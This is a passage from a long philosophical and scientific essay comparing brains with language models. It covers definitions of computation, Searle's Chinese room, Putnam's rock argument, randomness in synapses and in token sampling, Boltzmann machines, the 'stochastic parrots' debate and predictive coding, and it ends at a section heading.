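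Most functions are not computable. The rules of a Turing machine form a finite table, so one could list all the machines in order. One can then define a function that, for each number n, gives one more than the nth machine's output for n, or 0 if that machine never finishes. This function differs from the nth machine at n, so no machine computes it.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives a third definition in *Physical Computation*. In his view, a mechanism computes if its function is to process states by rules that depend only on how parts of those states differ, not on what they are made of. A mechanical till and an electronic calculator can therefore perform the same computation. A stomach doesn't compute, because how it processes food depends on the food's chemistry.

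The definition allows for mistakes because it mentions a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a malfunctioning computer that produces the wrong output. If computing is just a matter of causes and effects, the machine has correctly computed something else. Piccinini can say that it failed to compute what it should have. He thinks brains compute in this general sense, but neither like digital computers nor like analogue computers, which work with continuously varying quantities.

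Corey Maley (2023) objects in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that "whatever the material" can be read in two ways, one under which too many things compute and another under which brains may not. When Piccinini defended his account on a philosophy blog in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, the reader Eric Thomson raised a similar worry, asking whether a simple enzyme would count as a computer.

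### Richards and Lillicrap's case

In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on brains and on AI, argued that the dispute is mostly about words. Brette, who replied to them the same year, quotes their definition of a computer as physical machinery "that can in theory compute any computable function". The word "any" excludes a thrown ball, which in some sense calculates the curve it follows but can't calculate anything else, and nobody calls it a computer. Computer scientists do use the word for DNA computers and quantum computers, which work nothing like laptops, because they could in principle compute anything a laptop can.

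Richards and Lillicrap give three reasons for thinking that brains qualify:

- Brains are physical systems, as almost all neuroscientists accept.
- A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program by hand, limited only by time, memory and energy.
- Real neural circuits can presumably do whatever artificial neural networks can, and artificial networks can compute any computable function.

The pencil-and-paper argument is sound, but like Turing's account of the clerk it concerns only people who deliberately follow instructions.

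The argument from artificial networks depends on idealised networks. In 1991 Kurt Hornik proved that a network without loops can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, but a closer approximation may need a larger network. In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a single network with loops can do everything a Turing machine can. Their network stores the Turing machine's whole tape in the digits of its units' activity, which takes unlimited precision. Von Neumann estimated that nerve cells work to two or three decimal digits. Richards and Lillicrap could fairly answer that a laptop doesn't have unlimited memory either, and it still counts as a computer.

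Richards and Lillicrap agree with the sceptics that the brain isn't a computer in the everyday sense of the word. Like von Neumann, they contrast the brain's parallel work with a conventional computer's serial steps. They add that the brain doesn't keep discrete symbols in memory registers, and that it constantly controls a body whose movements change what it senses next. So they suggest that scientists state which definition they are using and ask what kind of computer the brain is, instead of whether it is one.

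### Who programs a brain?

Brette objects to the phrase "can in theory". He imagines an unlimited pile of electronic components. For any computable function, someone could wire some of them into a circuit that computes it, so the pile "can in theory" compute every such function. But the pile isn't a computer, because it has no machinery that takes instructions from a user and sets up the right circuit. In the same way, the proofs about idealised neurons show only that someone could choose connections that compute a given function.

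This is a good objection to the argument from artificial networks, but it doesn't answer the argument about pencil and paper, because a person can take instructions. Brette accepted in 2022 that an educated person who works through a multiplication is literally a computer in a trivial sense. In his 2026 book, *The Brain, In Theory*, he argues that not even a person can be a computer, because people are not programmable. His earlier view seems better, because a teacher can give a pupil the steps of long division, and the pupil can carry them out on numbers that neither has seen before.

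Whether anything programs the brain is a separate question. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who mapped the body's sensations and movements on the surface of the brain, thought that the brain is literally a computer and that a separate mind programs it. Most neuroscientists reject the idea of a separate mind, and Brette thinks that evolution and learning program the brain only metaphorically. He argues that the genome specifies proteins and constrains how a brain develops, but contains no map of the connections. Programmers write instructions to achieve a goal, whereas natural selection works on random changes. Learning follows its own rules and can't produce just any result, so a cat can't rewire itself to play chess.

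Brette also rejects the division between a program and the hardware that runs it. In a McCulloch-Pitts network, the modeller treats the connections as parameters, which stay fixed while the network runs, and the firing of the units as variables. Brette argues that only the modeller makes this distinction, because the connections in a brain also change, through the same natural processes as everything else, and no one sets them from outside.

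Language models only partly fit his definition of a computer. The chips they run on are programmable, but no engineer writes the model's weights. Backpropagation sets them by a fixed rule, so if a cat's learning doesn't count as programming, a language model's training doesn't either. Models still differ from a cat's brain in that a developer can overwrite any weight, and the weights stay fixed while the model writes.

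### Dominoes and tents

Brette also doubts that brains run algorithms, by which he means sequences of separate steps. In a post from his blog series *What is computational neuroscience?*, he compares a row of dominoes with a tent. When pushed, the dominoes fall one after another, which is something like an algorithm. When the tent is pushed, its poles, ropes and cloth all pull on one another at once. Physics describes exactly how the tent moves, but not as a series of steps. Brette thinks a brain is more like the tent, because its cells interact continuously with one another and with the world.

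The Hodgkin-Huxley equations show why this is easy to miss. A programmer who simulates a nerve impulse has to work out the voltage at one moment, then at a moment slightly later, and so on. The nerve's voltage doesn't change in such steps, and the steps belong only to the simulation. Brette's other example is a sealed box of gas with a heater and a pressure gauge. The pressure P depends on the temperature T by the law

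P = nRT/V

where n is the amount of gas, V the volume and R a constant. Someone who heats the gas from 300 to 600 degrees above absolute zero can read off twice the pressure. The box has calculated a function without an algorithm, and it isn't a computer.

These examples count against the idea that the brain works like a digital computer, but not against all computation. Engineers have long built analogue computers, which solve equations by letting voltages change continuously. Under Piccinini's definition, a mechanism can compute without separate steps if its function is to process continuously changing quantities by rule. The objection matters more for the claim that a brain and a language model take the same steps. A language model has definite steps, layer by layer and token by token, so anyone making this claim has to find those steps in the brain.

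### Chirimuuta's analogy

In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that computer models of the brain are analogies, neither literal truths nor mere metaphors. For example, neuroscientists often compare a pathway in the visual cortex with an artificial network trained to classify pictures. On the literal view, the pathway performs its own computation, which researchers try to discover. Chirimuuta thinks the brain and the network are alike only in some ways, and that which similarities count depends partly on the scientists' aims and techniques.

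The analogy also lets researchers leave out most of the brain's complexity, by separating the features of a nerve cell that handle information from those that only keep the cell alive. Chirimuuta warns that the omitted details may matter most for the abilities that have been hardest to reproduce in computers, such as learning from a single case.

Her view lets scientists use a model without first settling what computation is. If she is right, whether a brain and a language model are alike depends on the purpose of the comparison. They may be alike for predicting brain activity but not for explaining how children learn.

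Frances Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, defends the view that the brain literally computes, using Marr's theory of how the eye finds edges. The system smooths the image and then measures how the change in brightness changes from point to point. In a row of six points with brightness 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8, this can be calculated for each of the four middle points by adding its two neighbours and subtracting twice the point itself. The results are 0, 6, −6 and 0, and the sign flips where the dark part meets the bright part. In Egan's view, this describes a real causal pattern in the visual system, in which cells in the states that correspond to the inputs cause the state that corresponds to the output.

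Michael Kirchhoff disagrees with Egan in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*. He points out that Marr's formula, taken exactly, needs an infinitely long smoothing curve and infinitely precise numbers, which no physical system has. Egan replies that if this means the brain doesn't compute, then laptops don't either. Kirchhoff accepts that a laptop can only approximate the formula, though as closely as anyone likes, but he sees no evidence that nervous systems compute. Egan seems right that idealisation can't be the reason for saying that only laptops compute, since it affects brains and laptops alike.

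### The Chinese room

Two of the best-known arguments against computers as models of the mind come from Searle. The Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), concerns whether running a program is enough for understanding. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story didn't say so. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

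Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass in three batches of Chinese writing, together with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another by their shapes. Following the rules, he passes Chinese symbols back out. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything the computer does, and he understands no Chinese. His argument, which he restates in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, comes to this:

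1. A program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their form (syntax).
2. Minds have thoughts that are about something (semantics).
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The story of the room supports step 3. The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, leave the room and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

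This answer assumes that if the man understands no Chinese, nothing inside him does. Chalmers (1996) rejects that assumption in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. Just as one computer can run two separate programs at once, the man's brain supports one causal organisation and the marks he handles support another, so there may be two minds. Searle finds this absurd and says his critics assume that the system understands, though they can reply that he assumes it doesn't. The room gives no independent way to tell, so the argument depends on how far one trusts the intuition that a man shuffling symbols can't be part of something that understands them.

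The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer can't give it real understanding, from the broader one that the human mind is not a computational system. The Chinese room argument supports only the narrow conclusion, so even if it succeeds, it leaves open whether the brain computes. A brain could run programs and also have whatever else understanding needs. Searle granted in 1980 that a program might be part of the explanation of human understanding, though he saw no reason to believe it.

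### Computing in the eye of the observer

Ten years later Searle took up that question directly. He noticed that his earlier argument had assumed that computers, at least, really do handle symbols. But the 0s and 1s in a computer are voltages that engineers have decided to count as 0 and 1. They could have used water pipes instead, or even cats pulling on leashes. Searle concluded that syntax, unlike mass, depends on someone who treats physical states as symbols. In the same way, he argued, a rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only if somebody sits on it or thinks of it as one.

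Searle drew two conclusions from this. The one he considered less important was that any large enough object runs any program. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule this out. His main conclusion was that no one could ever *discover* that the brain is a computer, any more than they could discover that a nail computes how far to travel into a board. An ordinary computer has a user who interprets its states, but a brain has no such user unless we imagine a little person inside it.

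This is partly right, because nothing in the physics of a transistor makes 5 volts mean "one" rather than "zero". But a machine can have a definite structure even if the labels are arbitrary. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout turns a circuit that computes AND into one that computes OR, but no relabeling can turn it into a circuit that ignores one of its inputs, because its output depends on both. Similarly, a Venus flytrap usually closes only when something touches its trigger hairs twice within about twenty seconds, so it keeps a tally of two whether or not anyone is watching. Searle would answer that the plant merely has a mechanism and that "tally" is our word for it. Both sides would then agree about what the plant does and disagree about whether to call such a structure computation.

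Even if Searle is right, his argument does not separate brains from language models. The physical processes in a data centre, like those in a head, would count as computation only when someone interpreted them that way. It would still take experiments to find out whether the two sets of processes are alike.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave a proof of the claim about walls in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He claimed that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states and rules for passing from one to the next. If that is true, saying that a brain runs a program tells us nothing about the brain.

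Take an automaton with three states, a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Watch a rock for six minutes. Gravity and radiation from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical condition never repeats. Let s₁ stand for all the conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
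|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
| Traffic light | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

We can now call the rock "green" when it is in s₁ or s₄, "amber" when it is in s₂ or s₅, and "red" when it is in s₃ or s₆. The rock then goes from green to amber to red and back to green, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton of this kind and any other object that never repeats a state.

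Chalmers replies that the rock only happens to go through the right sequence, whereas a real traffic light always goes from green to amber. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might have ended up in a condition that isn't in the table. To run an automaton, a system must have states that would each cause the right next state, however the system came to be in them.

The point is clearer if the traffic light has an emergency button:

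| Present state | Next state if nobody presses | Next state if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Amber | Red |
| Amber | Red | Red |
| Red | Green | Red |

The automaton has six rules, and a six-minute run in which nobody presses the button uses only three of them. Putnam made his definitions to fit that one run, so they don't determine what the rock would have done if somebody had pressed the button. A tape recorder that plays the word "ninety-five" after someone says "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" isn't an adding machine for the same reason, since it would play the same word after any other sum.

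Chalmers found that his own first reply was too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a long sequence of states without repeating, and a dial, a part that stays wherever it is set. Then the rock does satisfy the causal requirement for every automaton that takes no input. He concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. The requirement is harder to meet for automata with inputs, but it is still too weak. A device that has a dial and keeps a record of every input counts as running every automaton with the same inputs and outputs as the device. For example, one machine might always print 0, while another tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. If the first machine had a dial and a record of its inputs, it would count as running the prime-tester.

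Chalmers's solution was to require that the states have parts. For example, a computer's memory has many cells, and each changes according to the contents of certain others. To run such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical part for each cell, and the parts must affect one another as the rules specify. A system faking this would need every part to record the previous state of every other part. With three parts, the records would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after a hundred steps, which no physical system could sustain. Chalmers left some puzzles open, such as how this requirement applies to real computers, which move data around instead of keeping each item in one place.

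Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that over a limited time any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a program on a particular run. That is true, and it is a serious problem for the view that running a program produces consciousness, since it is odd that what a system *would* have done in other circumstances should affect what it feels now. It is much less of a problem for computation, because what a calculator would have answered to other sums is part of what makes it a calculator.

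In 2024, Neal Anderson and Piccinini offered another criterion that rules out the rock, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who knows that a system is in a physical state standing for "green" should learn no more about the course of the computation than they would from the word "green" alone. But someone who learns that the rock is in s₄ also learns that this is the second green and that two minutes remain. The rock's physical states carry information that the automaton's states do not, so the rock isn't running the automaton.

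These replies defeat the claim that everything computes everything, but not the weaker claim, which Chalmers accepts, that every object runs some trivial automaton, such as one with a single state. Saying that a thing computes is therefore informative only if one also says what it computes.

### What the label settles

The answer to whether the brain computes depends on the definition, and so do the answers for other things:

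| | Brain | Simple pocket calculator | Computer running a language model | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a program that a user can replace | No | No | Yes | No |
| Could compute any computable function, given unlimited time and memory | Yes, if a person with pencil and paper counts | No | Yes | No |
| Has the function of processing states by rules that ignore the material | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |

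The third row gives the best reading of the premise that the brain computes. On that reading the premise is probably true, because nerve cells respond to patterns of impulses and the body uses the results to control what it does. But a pocket calculator also computes in this sense. If brains compute, they and language models belong to a very broad class of things, most of which neither predict words nor learn.

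A negative answer would settle more than a positive one, because if the brain doesn't compute in any sense, human thinking can't literally be the same kind of computation as a language model's, whatever the experimental results. Neuroscientists could still use language models as analogies, as Chirimuuta recommends.

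## Randomness in neurons and in language models

People who argue that brains and language models are alike also point out that both are stochastic, which means roughly that the same input can lead to different results on different occasions. But chance normally enters a language model at a single step, which a developer can switch off, whereas it enters a brain at a vast number of synapses, where nobody can switch it off.

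### Drawing a token

A language model computes its scores by a fixed procedure. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that the layers only multiply, add and rescale numbers, so the same text and the same weights give the same scores if the numerical conditions are also the same. Chance comes in afterwards, when a rule picks one token. The softmax function first turns the scores z into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how far apart these are:

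pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the formula divides e² (7.39), e¹ (2.72) and e⁰ (1) by their total, 11.11. A lower temperature favours the leading token and a higher one evens out the odds:

| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

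To draw a token, the program generates a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects the first token, one from 0.67 to 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. A draw of 0.8 selects the second token, but at temperature 0.5 the same draw would select the first. The number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure whose output only looks random, so a developer who restarts it from the same point gets the same text again.

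The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, so programs treat that setting as an instruction to take the top token every time. The answers should then be identical, but often they aren't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

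The cause was rounding. A computer keeps only so many digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The order in which a server adds up its numbers depends on how many other people's requests it is handling. The variation was therefore not random, but users couldn't see the other requests and had no way to know that. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that these tiny differences can change which token is chosen when the top two are almost equally likely. When the company made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers came out the same.

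### Synapses that fail

When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse does not always release neurotransmitter, a chemical that affects the next cell. According to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, most synapses release nothing about half the time. *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength* puts the chance of release at about 0.2 for some cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy* (Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues, 2012) reports that the chance also varies widely between synapses on the same nerve fibre.

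*Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites recordings in which the chance that every release site fails is 0.3 to 0.4 even with as many as ten sites. If the sites act independently, each one releases only about one time in ten, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

A cell that receives many spikes averages out some of this randomness. If 100 spikes arrive at synapses with a release probability of 0.2, the expected number of releases is 20, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so the total still typically varies by about a fifth. The junction between nerve and muscle is reliable because it has many release sites, even though each one is unreliable.

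### Spike counts that vary

Researchers measure a neuron's variability by showing an animal the same thing many times and counting its spikes each time. They calculate the Fano factor, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. If spikes came at random moments but at a constant average rate, the Fano factor would be 1. In 518 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of untrained monkeys, *Variability of Prefrontal Neuronal Discharges before and after Training* found an average of 1.42, with about 70 per cent of neurons between 1.0 and 1.5. At 1.42, a neuron that averages 10 spikes would have a variance of 14.2 and a standard deviation of about 3.8, so counts of 6 and 14 would both be ordinary.

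A Fano factor above 1 means that the firing rate drifts from one trial to the next, as *Dynamical patterns underlying response properties of cortical circuits* explains. In this example, irregular timing would account for 10 of the 14.2 and the drifting rate for the other 4.2. That split is rough because it assumes that timing is always equally irregular. Fayaz, Fakharian and Ghazizadeh (2022), in *Stimulus presentation can enhance spiking irregularity across subcortical and cortical regions*, found that this irregularity can increase when a stimulus appears.

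### Noise or unmeasured input?

An experimenter recording from one neuron is in much the same position as the user who asked about Feynman. The neuron receives thousands of inputs that the experimenter doesn't control or see, and these may differ even when the picture on the screen stays the same.

Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski tested how much of the irregularity comes from the neuron itself in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995). They injected current directly into single cells in slices of rat cortex, bypassing the synapses. When they repeated a steady current, the spike times drifted apart from one trial to the next. When they repeated a current that fluctuated like natural input, the spikes came at nearly the same times in each trial, often to within a millisecond. So the part of the cell that generates spikes is quite reliable, and most of the irregularity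 must come from the input it receives.

Some of that input reflects what the animal is doing. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice and found that the animals' own movements, including those of their faces, predicted part of the activity that earlier researchers might have called noise. But synaptic failures also affect the input a cell receives, and they depend on the random motion of individual molecules. Some of the variability is therefore as close to pure chance as anything in biology. Researchers have not agreed on how much, and any estimate would depend on what else the experimenter had measured.

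### Boltzmann machines

Randomness in the brain may be a defect that evolution couldn't remove, or it may be useful. One suggested use is saving energy. Releasing neurotransmitter takes a lot of energy, and *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* notes that failed releases may conserve a synapse's resources. In other theories, chance is part of the computation.

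David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Sejnowski gave it that role in an artificial network in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, as a McCulloch-Pitts cell does, but the total only sets the probability that the unit switches on:

p(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

Here x is the total input minus the threshold. With x = 1 and T = 1, the unit switches on 73 per cent of the time. The formula is the same as softmax for a choice between two options with scores of x and 0. Both come from nineteenth-century physics, where T is a real temperature and the formula gives the probability of finding a group of molecules in a particular state.

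Without randomness, such a network settles into the first stable state it reaches, even if a better one exists. Random switching lets it escape. It also means that the share of time the network spends in each state can represent a probability. For example, one unit might stand for "duck" and another for "rabbit", two readings of an ambiguous drawing. Each unit receives a constant input of 2 and, when on, reduces the other's input by 4. At temperature 1, "duck" switches on with a probability of 0.88 if "rabbit" is off and 0.12 if "rabbit" is on. Over a long run, the network spends about 44 per cent of its time with only "duck" on, 44 per cent with only "rabbit" on, 6 per cent with both on and 6 per cent with both off.

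The units in a Boltzmann machine switch on at random, unlike those in a language model. The machine learns by comparing how often two units are on together when the data hold some units fixed and when the network runs freely. It strengthens the connection between them if they are on together more often in the first case, and weakens it if less often. This takes many random updates, which is one reason engineers mostly moved to backpropagation.

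### Does variable activity represent uncertainty?

According to the neural sampling hypothesis, the cortex works somewhat like the duck-rabbit network. At each moment, the activity of a group of cells represents one possible interpretation of the scene, and more likely interpretations occur more often. Under this hypothesis, highly variable activity means that the brain is uncertain.

Sampling would explain why neurons' activity varies less once a stimulus appears, since the stimulus rules out many interpretations. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* compares a sampling model with earlier recordings from anaesthetised cats and awake macaques, and the variability falls in both the model and the animals. But the network in *Dynamical patterns underlying response properties of cortical circuits* shows a similar fall without any assumption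 that its activity represents uncertainty, so the fall alone is weak evidence for sampling.

Pietro Berkes and colleagues (2011) tested a more distinctive prediction. If 30 per cent of the edges in an animal's surroundings are vertical, a well-adjusted visual system should represent "vertical" 30 per cent of the time, averaged over many scenes. In the dark it has only its expectations to sample from, so it should still represent "vertical" 30 per cent of the time. Patterns of activity in the dark should therefore match the average patterns during natural scenes, and the match should develop as the animal learns about its surroundings. The team recorded from the visual cortex of awake ferrets between about one and five months old. The two sets of patterns were quite different in the youngest animals and very similar in the oldest, and the match was better for natural scenes than for artificial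 images.

Michael Okun and colleagues (2012) objected to this kind of evidence. In anaesthetised rats and cats, they found that the patterns mostly reflected the rise and fall of the whole population's firing, and reflected very little about which particular cells fire together. Simulated networks with fixed, random connections and no learning behaved similarly. Two sets of patterns can therefore match because overall firing fluctuates in the same way, even if the animal has learned nothing about edges. The ferret results fit the sampling hypothesis, but they are not strong evidence for it without a test that distinguishes it from this alternative.

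### Reasoning from a few samples

Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater apply the idea to reasoning in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016). They try to explain why people often see and move as if they weighed probabilities well, yet do badly on simple questions about probability. They propose that the brain calls up a few examples in proportion to how likely they are and judges from those, without calculating probabilities.

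Small samples lead to predictable errors. If an event has a probability of 0.1 and a person calls three examples to mind, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of them contains the event, in which case the person ignores it. Otherwise the event makes up at least a third of the sample, and the person greatly overestimates its probability.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) found support for this in *Measuring the Crowd Within*. They asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again either straight away or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after three weeks. If the first guess had used everything the person knew, a second guess should not have helped.

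The sampling account has more difficulty explaining the best-known error of this type. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former student activist, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If the true chances are 0.2 and 0.1 and people draw three examples for each, the feminist bank teller comes out ahead only about 15 per cent of the time. Unbiased samples of equal size can't put the less likely option ahead more than half the time, whatever the true chances are.

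So Sanborn and Chater need the samples to be biased. They suggest that the wording of a question affects where the search for examples begins, and a short search doesn't get far from its starting point. "Feminist" brings to mind cases that fit Linda, but "bank teller" doesn't. This is plausible, and it also explains why people judge a category more likely when the question lists its typical members. But the theory is harder to prove wrong if researchers can choose the starting point after seeing the answers.

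### Comparing the randomness step by step

| | Where chance enters | What the draw decides | How it affects later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | After the last layer, once per token | Which token comes next | The token joins the text, so every later score depends on it |
| Synapse | Each time a spike arrives | Whether the synapse releases neurotransmitter | It changes the next cell's voltage at once |
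| Boltzmann machine | Each time a unit updates | Whether the unit is on | It changes the input to connected units |
| Person, according to Sanborn and Chater | Each time an example comes to mind | Which example it is | The next example tends to be similar |

In all four, a random draw affects what happens later. A single token can matter a great deal when a language model controls other software. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a customer-service system might ask a question on one run and pass the case to a human on the next.

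A language model, though, computes a probability for every token before it draws one. It has these probabilities even if it never draws, and it still writes fluent text at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. A Boltzmann machine has no such list and can only represent a probability by drawing repeatedly. If Sanborn and Chater are right, the same is true of people, which makes them more like Boltzmann machines than language models in this respect and explains why they are bad at stating probabilities.

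The closest thing to a failing synapse in artificial networks is dropout, a training method that randomly sets some units' activity to zero. Developers turn it off when the finished model is used. Brains and language models both use chance, but this does little to show that they take the same steps, and engineers can remove the chance from a language model without changing much else about it.

### "Stochastic parrots"

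The phrase people quote most often in this connection isn't mainly about chance. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". Their argument was:

1. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings.
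2. The training data contain only forms.
3. So the model has no access to meaning.
4. Its text seems coherent because readers supply the meaning, as they do with text from people.

The argument would apply equally to a model that always took the top token. In the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the linguist Emily Bender says that "stochastic parrot" includes the word "stochastic" because the output follows a probability distribution and doesn't repeat the training text verbatim. She adds that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the noun, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. Lin points out that the missing meaning was only one part of a broader critique, which also covered the models' size, the sources of their data and the harm that synthetic text can do.

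Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had already made the point about meaning in a 2020 fable, which *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023) retells. Two people on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts to impersonate one of them. The other person then writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

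This prediction about behaviour hasn't held up for language models, which can give sensible advice about bears because people have written so much about them. Bender could reply that the advice still means nothing to the model. The computational linguist Christopher Manning rejects step 3 of the argument, the inference from form alone to no meaning, because he thinks a word's meaning lies largely in the contexts where people use it. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think the parrot metaphor suited early models but not the newer ones that write out intermediate steps, test them and correct their own mistakes. "Haphazardly" also no longer fits well, since Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate step for Texas in a model's processing of the Dallas sentence.

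On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil that people who say this devalue themselves to match what the model can do. Altman was joking, but others make the same claim seriously. Unreliable synapses show that people are stochastic, but they are no evidence that people are parrots, putting words together without meaning anything by them. Bender argues that people who know a language always take in the linguistic form together with a guess at the speaker's meaning. A defender of Altman's claim would have to argue that the human grasp of meaning is itself only learned prediction.

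## Prediction as a theory of the brain

People who liken minds to language models often appeal to a well-developed theory in neuroscience that the brain is a prediction machine. In the best-known version of the theory, though, the brain mostly predicts the input it is receiving now rather than what comes next, and recordings from animals only partly support this version.

### From Helmholtz to picture compression

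The pattern of light on the retina is flat, and many different scenes could produce it. In his *Handbook of Physiological Optics* (1856–1867), Helmholtz argued that the mind settles on a cause by unconscious inference from past experience. He thought we see whatever objects would normally have to be there to produce the same effect on the nerves. For example, someone who presses the outer corner of a closed eye sees a patch of light towards the nose, even though they know the finger is causing it, because light that reaches that part of the retina usually comes from the nose side.

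Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, calls these inferences "smart bets". They depend on learning. Helmholtz remembered passing a church tower as a small child, seeing people on its gallery, and asking his mother to reach up and take down the little dolls, because he hadn't yet learned how much smaller things look from a distance. His theory was about inferring the probable cause of an effect, not about forecasting.

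Predictive coding, like earlier theories of the brain, borrowed from the communication technology of its time. The term comes from telecommunications. In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs worked out how to send pictures with less data by transmitting only what the receiver could not predict. Neighbouring points in a picture usually have similar brightness, so the simplest prediction is that each point matches the one before. A row with brightness 100, 100, 101, 101 and 180 is sent as 100, 0, 1, 0 and 79. The small numbers take up less room, and the large one marks an edge. In the 1980s researchers used the same idea to explain why cells in the retina respond weakly to even patches and strongly to edges.

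### One step of predictive coding

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied the idea to the visual cortex, where areas form a rough hierarchy with connections running both up and down. They proposed that the downward connections carry predictions of the activity below and the upward connections carry what the predictions missed. In their model, each level uses these errors to improve its estimate of what is causing the input.

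With one input and one cell, the calculation is:

prediction = weight × estimate

error = input − prediction

new estimate = old estimate + step × weight × error

Suppose that the input is 10, the weight is 2 and the current estimate is 3. The prediction is 6 and the error is 4. With a step of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, to 3.8. The prediction is then 7.6 and the error 2.4. The cycle repeats while the input stays the same:

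| Cycle | Estimate | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.28 | 8.56 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 4.57 | 9.14 | 0.86 |

Based on the input alone, the estimate would settle at 5, where the prediction equals the input. But the cell also receives a prediction from the level above. If that level predicts 4 and the two sources count equally, the estimate settles at 4.8, which leaves a small error at each level. If the input is noisier, with four times the variance, it counts for less and the estimate settles at 4.5. Theorists call the weight given to an error its precision.

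Learning also reduces this error, but much more slowly, by changing the weight of the connection. The weight increases by the error times the estimate times a small learning step. With an error of 0.4, an estimate of 4.8 and a learning step of 0.01, it goes from 2 to about 2.02, so the next prediction from the same estimate will be slightly better.

### What Rao and Ballard's network reproduced

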